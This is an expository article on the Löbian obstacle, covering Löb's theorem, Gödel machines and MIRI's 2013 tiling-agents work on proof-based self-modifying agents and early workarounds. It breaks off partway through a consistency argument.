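# The Löbian obstacle: why agents that act on proofs cannot trust successors like themselves, and the research that followed

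## Why a consistent theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the theory of self-modifying artificial intelligence. An agent that acts only on what it can prove seems unable to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, described the obstacle in 2013. It stems from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which limits what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the subject, which explains that MIRI's papers kept citing the theorem because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

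### Theories, and proofs as numbers

A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its axioms describe zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and include the principle of mathematical induction. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger, and mathematicians can formalise most of their subject in it. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A simple program can check a proof. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that some proof in T ends in φ.

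A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Because anything can be derived from a contradiction, this is equivalent to never proving ⊥, a symbol for some fixed falsehood such as 1 + 2 = 5. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements (an example comes below).

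The language of PA describes numbers and has no terms for statements or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this by giving every statement a number. In one possible code, the symbol 0 is 11 and the equals sign is 12, so the statement 0 = 0 has the number 111211. A proof is a list of statements, so it can be given a number too. "The list numbered p is a correct proof in T of the statement numbered x" is then a relation between two numbers, and a program can decide whether it holds. Gödel showed that arithmetic contains a formula, Proof(p, x), that PA proves for any two given numbers when the relation holds between them, and whose negation PA proves when it does not.

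The symbol ⌜φ⌝ denotes the number that encodes φ. The formula □φ, read "box φ", abbreviates the arithmetical statement "there is a number p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)", which means that φ has a proof in T. When more than one theory is involved, a subscript names the theory, as in □_T φ. Later work also uses the subscript for a limit on proof length.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that □φ contains only the number of φ, not φ itself. φ and □φ are separate statements about numbers, and the notation does not guarantee that if one is true, the other is too.

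### Three conditions on provability

Everything that follows relies on three facts about the box, called the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions. They hold for PA, ZFC and any reasonable theory that contains enough arithmetic.

- **P1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Whatever has a proof, provably has a proof. The proof of φ has some number, and confirming that this number codes a correct proof is a finite calculation that T's axioms are strong enough to carry out.
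- **P2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "φ implies ψ" and a proof of φ, write one after the other and add ψ as a last line. The result is a proof of ψ, and T proves that this always works.
- **P3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is P1 carried out inside T: T proves that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has a proof as well.

The first two each take a few lines to verify for PA. Verifying the third requires writing out the argument for P1 in arithmetic. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" and leaves it to the specialist literature.

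P1 is a rule about theorems, not the implication φ → □φ, which is false when φ is true but has no proof in T.

The list leaves out a fourth principle, □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ". The set of these statements, one for each φ, is the soundness schema for T. Anyone who trusts T believes all of them, but Löb showed that T proves □φ → φ only when T proves φ.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle. Gödel had constructed a statement that expresses its own unprovability and had shown that a consistent theory cannot prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a statement that expresses its own provability. Does it have a proof or not? Nothing obvious settles the matter, since either answer seems to fit. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that it depends on which formula one picks to express provability, though Henkin thought the formulas Kreisel had picked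 were contrived. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that for the ordinary provability formula such a statement always has a proof. A referee had suggested to him that the method gave a more general result, and Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, report that Henkin himself later confirmed he had been that referee. The general result is what now carries Löb's name:

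> **Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that any statement implies φ. So T proves □φ → φ, an instance of its soundness schema, exactly when it proves φ, and the instance then adds nothing. The theorem also answers Henkin's question of whether a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H is itself provable. The equivalence gives T ⊢ □H → H, so T ⊢ H by Löb's theorem.

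The proof of Löb's theorem adapts a paradox, which *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives in the form "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Call the sentence S and suppose it is true. Then Santa Claus exists if S is true, and S is true by supposition, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true without the supposition, and Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning would prove anything. Löb remarked at the end of his paper that it never uses the word "not", which sets it apart from "this sentence is false".

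Löb's step was to replace "is true" with "has a proof". He needed a statement L that expresses "if L has a proof, then φ". PA offers no word for "this sentence", so L must refer to itself by way of its number. Let sub(a) be the number of the statement one gets by taking the formula numbered a and writing the number a itself in place of its variable. Now consider the formula

"if the statement numbered sub(a) has a proof, then φ",

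which contains the variable a and has some number of its own, say k. Put k in for a. The result is

"if the statement numbered sub(k) has a proof, then φ".

By definition, sub(k) is the number of the statement you get by replacing the variable in formula k with the number k. That is the statement just constructed, L, so L refers to itself. Constructing L does not prove it, just as writing down 1 + 2 = 5 does not prove that equation.

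Now suppose, as the theorem requires, that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Each line below is a theorem of T.

1. **L ↔ (□L → φ).** The construction of L guarantees this.
2. **L → (□L → φ).** One half of line 1.
3. **□(L → (□L → φ)).** Line 2 has a proof, so by P1 T proves that it has one.
4. **□L → □(□L → φ).** By P2. If L has a proof, then so does "if L has a proof, then φ".
5. **□L → (□□L → □φ).** By P2 again. If L has a proof, then a proof of "L has a proof" would give a proof of φ.
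6. **□L → □□L.** This is P3. If L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too.
7. **□L → □φ.** From lines 5 and 6. If L has a proof, then φ has a proof.
8. **□φ → φ.** The hypothesis of the theorem. If φ has a proof, then φ.
9. **□L → φ.** From lines 7 and 8. If L has a proof, then φ.
10. **L.** Line 9 is what L expresses, so by line 1 it gives L. At this point L has a proof.
11. **□L.** From line 10 by P1. T proves that L has a proof.
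12. **φ.** From lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the hypothesis □φ → φ only once, at line 8. Lines 1 to 7 are theorems of PA for every φ, even 1 + 2 = 5, and they are harmless because they establish only □φ, not φ itself. The Santa Claus argument moves freely from "S is true" to S, but supposing □L does not give L, and everything derived from that supposition stays inside a □. The hypothesis supplies the missing step for φ alone. This is enough to complete the rest of the paradox's reasoning, except that here the result is a legitimate proof of φ.

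T can also reproduce the whole argument internally, which gives the formalised version of the theorem, T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

When φ is ⊥, □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means "if ⊥ has a proof, then ⊥". Because ⊥ is false, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the arithmetical statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, T proves ⊥, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931 with an outline of a proof.

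Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, explains that unless mathematics is inconsistent, it can't be proved that two plus two is five, and it also can't be proved that this can't be proved. More generally, a consistent theory cannot prove "X has no proof in this theory" for any X. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one statement lacks a proof would prove the theory consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

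Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies Löb's theorem. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. T′ proves that φ has no proof in T. T′ also proves that if φ has no proof in T, then T′ is consistent, because a contradiction in T′ would give a proof of φ in T. So T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

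Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives one instance of the soundness schema that T cannot prove, the one for ⊥, and Gödel noted in 1933 that no theory containing arithmetic proves the whole schema. This leaves open whether T might prove most instances, with a few exceptions. Löb's theorem rules that out, because it shows that T proves the instance for a sentence only if T already proves the sentence itself.

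Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom gives the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so the new axiom creates no contradiction. The resulting theory proves that PA is inconsistent, which is false. It also proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction in PA carries over to the larger theory.

A proof of T's consistency from inside T would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But the missing schema causes a practical problem when somebody tries to use T's proofs without looking at them.

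### One proof in hand, all proofs in advance

Let G be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician accepts PA's axioms and rules and reasons only with them.

A colleague hands a mathematician a proof of G in PA. She checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and so arrives at G. She accepts G without needing to believe that PA is sound, because she has carried out the reasoning herself. The same would work for any proof she was given.

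On another day the colleague sends only a message saying that a trustworthy computer has found a proof of G in PA, but the file is too large to send. Now she has □G. To infer G from this, she needs □G → G, which by Löb's theorem PA proves only if it already proves G. Her three conditions let her derive □□G, □□□G and so on from □G, but never G itself. She cannot infer G from the news that a proof exists, though she could search for the proof herself and, if the message was right, would eventually find it.

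Let G be Goldbach's conjecture. For each particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of G, then G". If n does code a proof, PA proves G, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA proves that it does not, because Gödel's formula is exact, and the conditional follows because its condition is false. So PA proves the conditional for each number separately. The general statement, "for every n, if n codes a proof of G, then G", is equivalent to □G → G, which PA proves only if it proves G. As Yudkowsky notes in the *Cartoon Guide*, a proof in PA that the conjecture is true if PA proves it would therefore be enough to prove the conjecture.

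Replacing G with 1 + 2 = 5 gives a clearer example. The sentence "If PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" is true because PA is consistent and so does not prove 1 + 2 = 5. But PA does not prove the sentence itself, and would be inconsistent if it did.

### Stronger theories: T+1, T+2 and beyond

The mathematician can escape by adding an axiom that PA is sound, since she already believes it. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that anyone who claims to see that a set of axioms is correct must do something like this, because she also sees that the axioms are consistent, which cannot be derived from the axioms themselves.

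Let T+1 be the theory T plus its soundness schema, which contains the axiom □_T φ → φ for every φ. When T is PA, the message about Goldbach becomes usable, because PA+1 proves G from □_PA G. PA+1 also proves that PA is consistent, using the axiom for φ = ⊥. If T is sound, every new axiom is true, so T+1 is also sound.

T+1 still has a definite list of axioms and meets the three conditions, with the box now meaning provability in T+1, so Löb's theorem applies to it too. T+1 proves the soundness of T but not its own. If the computer had found its proof of G in PA+1, the mathematician would be stuck as before. She can move up to T+2, which adds □_{T+1} φ → φ for every φ, and then to T+3. In general, T+(n+1) consists of T+n and the soundness schema for T+n. Each theory in the series proves the soundness of all those below it.

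A single theory U whose axioms include the soundness schema for U itself cannot replace the hierarchy of theories, because U would be inconsistent. Gödel numbering lets us write down such a theory, by the same trick that produced L. But then U ⊢ □_U φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem U ⊢ φ for every φ, including 1 + 2 = 5.

Combining T, T+1, T+2 and all the rest into one theory, usually written T+ω, does not solve the problem either. T+ω proves the soundness of every T+n, but it still has a definite list of axioms, so Löb's theorem applies and it does not prove its own soundness. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same process for ZFC, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas, and continues it through the infinite ordinals until the language of the theory can no longer describe the combined axioms.

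A proof in T+1 that T is sound will not persuade anyone who doubts T, because T+1 includes every axiom of T.

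## How the obstacle was found in agents that act on proofs, up to 2013

The mathematician who receives the message about Goldbach's conjecture loses only time, since she can look for the proof herself. The gap between "a proof exists" and "it is true" is a more serious problem for a machine that rewrites its own program whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite is an improvement, because the new program will base its decisions on proofs that the old one has not checked.

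### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, worked out a design for such a machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with a program p, which has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method, however poor. The other searches for proofs in a formal system A, whose axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the text of p itself. The axioms also specify a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

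The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. Put simply, a target theorem has the form

u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(keep running p at time t).

The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof also takes time. If the check finishes before t, the machine waits until t and then hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

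While p keeps running, it goes on looking for better replacements, so a proof that switching beats not switching already accounts for whatever p might find by waiting. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem relies on this. According to the theorem, if A is consistent, then whenever the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for another replacement. But the argument needs A to be sound, not just consistent. A consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA does with □⊥ added as an axiom, and a false target theorem would make a bad switch look like a good one.

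Schmidhuber also concluded that a proof of a target theorem shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects, so all the "meta-levels" of the system collapse into one. This is true of any such proof the machine finds, but one is hard to find when the replacement also searches for proofs in A. The value of that replacement depends on the switches it will make later. The natural reason to expect those switches to be improvements is that the target theorems A proves are true, but A cannot prove this about itself.

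Schmidhuber's examples of easy target theorems mostly avoid the problem. In one, the machine begins with a very general method that needs an enormous set-up phase, in an environment that gives a reward for each press of a lever. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The replacement only presses a lever, so the machine does not have to trust its reasoning. In another example, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine of its proof searcher. Schmidhuber expected it to be easy to prove that this is an improvement, because the machine needs to show only which option is better, without computing the actual utilities. Comparing two searchers that use the same axioms does require less than proving that either can be trusted. But if the machine cannot rule out that its later switches will be harmful, it also cannot assume that reaching them sooner is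 good.

He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but this did not worry him, since humans could do little in such a case either. However, humans do accept conclusions of this kind. Mathematicians believe that PA is sound, even though PA cannot prove it.

### Weaver's rational actor

The mathematician Nik Weaver came across the same gap while working in the philosophy of mathematics. Predicativists accept only sets that can be built up from things already defined. Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte had independently argued that this position can justify reasoning along the infinite ordinals (the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones) below the ordinal Γ₀, and no further. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, posted by 2005, Weaver objected to any such limit. Suppose we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set S.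 Then the actor should be able to see this too, and go beyond S, for instance by asserting that S is consistent. So S did not contain everything the actor would accept.

Weaver listed several ways around the objection. The actor might not recognise S as a legitimate set, or might lack the language to express its consistency. Or perhaps he sees that each statement in S has a proof he would accept, but still cannot accept them all. Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would block this step, but by Löb's theorem, a reasoner who believes exactly the theorems of PA is in that position. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff quoted the passage about this last possibility in 2013, they left out the "perhaps" that marks it as one of several.

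Feferman wrote a detailed critique of the paper, and Weaver (2005) announced in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"* that he had answered it. The sharpest reply to the general objection came on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics. Koskensilta (2006), in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, called the objection largely a red herring and gave a counterexample. Koskensilta accepts the existence of measurable cardinals, infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any, and so believes that ZFC with such a cardinal added is consistent. If it is, then for each number n, Weaver would accept "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in that theory", because a finite check settles each case. But this gives him no reason to accept the general statement that no number codes such a proof, which amounts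 to accepting the theory's consistency.

The counterexample works because Koskensilta holds a belief that Weaver may not share. Koskensilta conceded that the case of Γ₀ might be different, because there Weaver claimed that the predicativist has the same evidence as the observer. The agents in the 2013 paper are even more clearly in this second situation, since the agent that judges has the same axioms as the agent it judges.

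Yudkowsky brought the problem to AI in a 2011 talk on open problems in Friendly AI, his term for AI that reliably keeps to good goals. He presented Löb's theorem as a difficulty for any machine that requires a proof before it modifies itself. He and Herreshoff then worked on the problem at MIRI. According to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano and another in April 2013.

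### One agent approves another

The October 2013 version, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, treats self-modification as a case of building another agent. An AI that rewrites itself builds a successor that runs on the same hardware and replaces it. Since most rewrites should leave most of the program unchanged, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The design then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

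The agents act in a known, deterministic environment and either reach their goal or don't. Each agent reasons in a fixed theory T, such as PA or ZFC, and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action leads to the goal or changes nothing.

In the paper's example, an agent can write numbers into two registers. It gains 20 dollars if the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, which only 2 and 6 do, in either order. It loses 1000 dollars if it writes any other pair, and gains nothing if it leaves the registers alone. An agent that guessed would need to be right more than 98 per cent of the time to do better than one that never touched the registers, so there is good reason to insist on proof.

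Let S(x, y) stand for "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". Agent A1 is thinking of building agent A0 to do the job, perhaps because A0 will run on a faster computer. (The numbers count down, so A0 is the successor.) A0 searches for proofs in T, and it writes a pair x, y only after it has found a proof of S(x, y). Let W(x, y) stand for "A0 writes x and y". A1 has A0's program in front of it and can prove in T that the program does what its design requires:

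(1) For all x and y, W(x, y) → □S(x, y).

A1 can also prove that if A0 writes nothing, nothing happens. But building A0 is itself an action, so A1 may take it only if it can prove that A0 will not write a wrong pair:

(2) For all x and y, W(x, y) → S(x, y).

The step from (1) to (2) needs

(3) For all x and y, □S(x, y) → S(x, y).

This is part of the soundness schema for T, in a form that allows number variables. For example, the pair 1, 1 has sum 2, so S(1, 1) is false, and T proves that it is false. For this pair, (3) therefore amounts to the claim that T has no proof of S(1, 1). If T is consistent, it cannot prove such a claim about any statement. The same is true of every other wrong pair.

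So A1 cannot rule out that A0 will write 1 and 1 and lose 1000 dollars. A1 has checked A0's program line by line and does not doubt it, but it cannot rule out that T itself proves S(1, 1). Yet A1 acts on proofs in T, and if it had found the proof of S(2, 6) itself, it would have written the numbers at once.

The right pair causes no difficulty, because T proves S(2, 6) and therefore that instance of (3). By Löb's theorem, A1 can rely on A0's proofs for exactly the results that A1 has already proved, so A1 does not need A0 for them.

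For a goal this simple, a designer could give A0 a routine that adds and multiplies the candidate numbers and compares the results with 8 and 12. T proves such a routine correct, so A1 could approve A0 without trusting any proofs. This approach fails when no finite calculation settles whether an action reaches the goal. For example, if the goal is that some machine should never fail, A0 has to rely on general proofs. The approach also fails when A0's possible actions include building further agents.

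### Trust that runs out

A1 can approve A0 if A1 reasons in a stronger theory, such as T+1. From here on, the soundness schema covers formulas with number variables, so T+1 includes axioms of the form "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". A1 can then derive (3) from the axioms of T+1, so it gets from (1) to (2) and builds A0.

A0 reasons in T and can do the register task, but it cannot approve a successor that uses T. For two generations of successors, the designers must start with T+2, and for three, with T+3. An agent that starts in T+n can approve a successor that uses T+(n−1), which can approve one that uses T+(n−2), and so on until the nth successor uses T. From then on, each agent can approve only successors that use a theory weaker than its own.

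Each time an agent rewrites itself, however small the edit, it moves down one theory, because the edited version is a successor that acts on what it proves in some theory. A program that started in T+1,000,000 and changed itself a thousand times a day would reach T in a thousand days.

An agent that starts with T+ω still has to give its successor some particular T+n, because T+ω does not prove its own soundness. The agent can choose n as large as it likes, but each later successor must then use a smaller n. The agent also cannot approve a successor that will pick its own n later, because a successor free to use any T+n has in effect the strength of T+ω.

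Larger ordinals only postpone this. An agent might start in T+(ω+3), and its successors would use T+(ω+2), T+(ω+1) and T+ω before one of them had to choose a finite number. Or the first agent might start in T+(ω×2) and give its successor T+(ω+1,000,000). The line would then take a million generations to reach T+ω, where an agent would again have to choose a finite number. The ordinals are well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member, so a sequence that keeps falling must stop after finitely many steps. However high the first agent starts, its line of successors must end, although the agents along the way can decide when.

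Later agents in the descent also lose some of their ability to reason. Goodstein sequences illustrate this. To start one, write a number using only powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Beginning with 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Beginning with 4, which is 2², gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60, and the numbers keep rising for an astronomically long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

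PA proves separately for each starting number that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and it can even prove that it has a proof for every starting number. PA+1 includes the axiom "for every n, if PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0, then it does", so it can prove the general theorem. Suppose a reward depends on running a program that works through Goodstein sequences and must always halt. An agent using PA+1 can approve the program, but the successor it can build uses PA and cannot. A designer who wanted self-improving agents would instead get a series in which each generation can prove less than the one before.

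### Three fixes that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff went through several ways of repairing the agents' rule of action before turning to those that partly worked.

A1 learns only that A0 has proved S(x, y), so one might let agents act on a looser standard that allows for this. Let P(x, y) be a statement that T proves equivalent to "S(x, y), or T proves P(x, y)". Such a P exists because Gödel numbering lets a statement refer to itself. An agent would write x and y once it had proved P(x, y). When A0 writes a pair, A1 knows that T proves P(x, y), so by the definition of P it can conclude P(x, y) itself, just as A0 did. One might also expect that the chain of proofs about proofs must eventually end in S(x, y).

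The definition of P lets T prove "if T proves P(x, y), then P(x, y)", so by Löb's theorem T proves P(x, y) for every pair of numbers, right or wrong. P behaves like the statement in Henkin's puzzle. Agents using this standard approve their successors without difficulty, but they will also write 1 and 1 and lose 1000 dollars.

No consistent theory of this kind can prove its own soundness, but perhaps each could prove the soundness of another theory just as strong. Let U0, U1, U2 and so on be an endless sequence of theories, each containing T and the soundness schema for the next. An agent using U0 could then approve a successor using U1, which could approve one using U2, and so on, without the theories getting weaker.

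This tower fails because its theories all have the same form. Raising the number of every theory mentioned in a U0 proof by one gives a proof in U1. U0 can prove this, so for any φ that does not mention the theories in the tower, U0 proves that if U0 proves φ, then U1 proves φ. By its own axioms, U0 also proves that if U1 proves φ, then φ. U0 therefore proves that if U0 proves φ, then φ. With ⊥ in place of φ, this means U0 proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The first working construction, in the next section, is a version of this tower in which U0 can no longer carry out the renumbering.

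Because we trust T, a proof that T proves S(x, y) is good enough for us, so we could let an agent act on □S(x, y) as well as on S(x, y). But then A0, built to the same design, may also act on □S(x, y), and A1 learns only that A0 has proved □S(x, y). A1 would therefore have to act on □□S(x, y), and an agent above A1 would have to act on three boxes. The obvious generalisation is to let every agent act once it has proved D(x, y), the statement that S(x, y) holds with some number of boxes in front of it, possibly none.

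If A0 writes x and y, A1 knows that T proves D(x, y). A1 could conclude D(x, y) itself if it could add one to the number of boxes, but it has no particular number to add one to. T has proved only "there is a number of boxes such that...", and A1 would again have to trust T to conclude that such a number exists. If A1 could always make that inference, Löb's theorem would give it a proof of D(x, y) for every pair, and the agents would again approve 1 and 1.

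Weaver took part in a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic in December 2013. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) reports a smaller version of the same problem, suggested by the mathematician Cameron Freer. Suppose a machine that may act on a statement φ, on □φ, on □□φ and so on proves "φ or □φ". Either φ is true, or it has a proof and so is true, so the machine ought to be allowed to act. Yet it cannot in general derive φ, or φ with any particular number of boxes in front. Weaver also shows that deleting all the boxes and acting on what remains fails. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

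### What gives rise to the obstacle

Each repair failed at the same place. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named three principles that the agents were expected to satisfy, and claimed that the obstacle arises only from all three together.

The Vingean principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody can foresee in detail what a greater intelligence will do. It requires an agent to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. In formal terms, A1 may reason about all the actions open to A0 but may not work out which one A0 will take. Without this requirement, the register problem goes away, because A1 can simulate A0, find that it will write 2 and 6, check the sum and the product, and establish (2) without using (3). But then A1 has done all of A0's thinking, so there was no point in building A0.

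Under the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors much like itself. Without this principle, agents could use the descending theories T+n. For example, starting in T+1 is enough for an agent that needs only one generation of helpers.

The naturalistic principle holds that agents should think of themselves as part of the world, so A1 has to judge building A0 by its consequences, as it judges any other action. An agent designed without this principle could have a separate rule for self-modification, such as one allowing any successor with the same theory and the same criterion of action. Agents could then keep building successors of the same design forever without proving anything about the results. The rule would reflect the designer's trust in T, but the agent still could not show why its successor is safe to build.

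On this analysis, the obstacle does not show up in ordinary software because a program that installs a fixed update need not be able to approve further programs of its own kind, and a person usually decides whether the update is good. The Gödel machine runs into trouble because Schmidhuber wanted it to apply one criterion to all rewrites, including those that replace the searcher, and to judge them by reasoning about their consequences.

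### What a solution would have to provide

The paper also sets out four desiderata, or properties that a satisfactory system of agents should have. The most obvious is indefinitely tiling trust, meaning an agent should be able to approve a successor that can approve its own successor, and so on without end, while the theories they use never fall below some fixed level of strength.

Two others concern proofs that an agent does not have in front of it. Reflective trust requires that an agent that knows it could prove something should be able to act on that knowledge. Weaver's example is a proof too long for any machine to write out, though a short argument establishes that it exists. Naturalistic trust extends this to reasoning done elsewhere in the agent's environment. In Weaver's version, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory and reports when it has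 found one that matters. The machine is as stuck as the mathematician with her message about Goldbach's conjecture, and has to fetch the proof and check every line.

These two are easier to handle than the obstacle itself, as Weaver pointed out. The machine only has to be programmed so that □φ entitles it to act whenever φ does. It can then act on the assistant's report that it has proved φ, because the report concerns one known statement. In the register example, however, A1 has to approve A0 before A0 has proved anything, and the approval must cover every pair that A0 might write.

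The remaining desideratum is coherent quantified belief, which means that if an agent proves that for every n it can prove φ(n), it should be able to conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory with this property. Weaver showed in his 2013 paper that no consistent theory can have it if the theory has a definite list of axioms and contains PA.

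His proof uses the formula φ(n), "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory". If n does not code such a proof, a finite check confirms this, so the theory proves φ(n). If n does code such a proof, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). The theory can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that, for every n, it proves φ(n). If it had coherent quantified belief, it could then conclude that φ(n) holds for every n. It would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

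In his paper on predicativism, Weaver had found it hard to imagine beliefs that would let an actor see that he would accept each statement in a set and still stop him from accepting them all. His proof shows that every consistent theory of this kind has this effect for at least one set of statements, the same sort of set that Koskensilta had used against him. Agents that reason in a single fixed theory therefore cannot meet the desideratum as stated, whether or not they meet the other three. Weaver still thought that a proof of "for every n, □φ(n)" ought to license the same actions as a proof of "for every n, φ(n)", and he looked for a principled way to let the agent act on the first kind of proof without adding the missing inference to its theory.

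### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim

In note 5 of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explained that they offered the formalism to expose difficulties, and did not claim that anyone should build an AI that proves theorems in PA or ZFC before each action. Because the formalism is simple, one can find the exact line of the argument at which the agents fail.

The disclaimer leaves open how far the difficulty extends beyond such agents, which require certainty in the sense that an action either provably reaches the goal or does not. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out, also in 2013, that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They add that Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves. A later section covers attempts to show this.

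## The first workarounds and what each gave up, 2012–2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions that let agents act only on proofs and still approve an endless chain of successors. Marcello Herreshoff built an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, had found the other in 2012, using a single theory whose language includes an unspecified number κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded both as technical victories but would not have wanted a real agent to hold either set of beliefs.

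### A tower with a condition on every step

Herreshoff repaired the tower U0, U1, U2 and so on, which collapsed because U0 could renumber its own proofs and so prove itself consistent. The repaired theories are T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on, where T is PA. Each T−n contains the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

"if ψ(n), then for every x, if T−(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

Here ψ(n) means "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Without the condition "if ψ(n)", this would be the old tower.

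If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then ψ(n) is true of every number, and PA can confirm it for any particular number by a finite check. T−0 therefore proves ψ(0), the condition on its soundness schema for T−1, and so proves the full schema. In the register example, A1 can use T−0 and give A0 the theory T−1. A1 knows that A0 writes x and y only after proving S(x, y) in T−1, and from this it derives S(x, y). In the same way, A0 can approve a successor that uses T−2. The sequence of theories is infinite, and every theory in it is at least as strong as PA.

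The definition looks circular, because each theory's axioms mention the next theory, whose axioms mention the one after that. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Will Sawin, with some help from Fallenstein, proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind. Stiennon (2013) wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein describes the note as one of seven that participants wrote in "quick and somewhat dirty form".

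Such a sequence exists because Gödel numbering allows a program that lists the axioms of T−n to refer to its own code. Löb's theorem shows that there is only one. Suppose two sequences fit the definition, and let E be the statement that they have the same theorems at every level. If PA proves E, then every theory in either sequence also proves E and can therefore derive its counterpart's axioms. So if PA proves E, E is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

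The renumbering that undid the old tower fails here because it also changes the conditions. A step that used ψ(5) now needs ψ(6). T−0 can check ψ(6), or ψ of any other given number. But to prove that renumbering works for all proofs, it would have to prove that ψ holds for every number, which amounts to proving that ZF is consistent, and T−0 cannot do that.

### Looking for the first false line

The old tower also seemed consistent until somebody found a contradiction in it, so the new one needs a consistency proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume that T−0 proves 0 = 1 and look for the first false line in that derivation. They work in a slightly stronger theory, PA*, which adds to PA a predicate for truth in arithmetic and the axioms that govern it. PA* proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of proof lead only from truths to truths.

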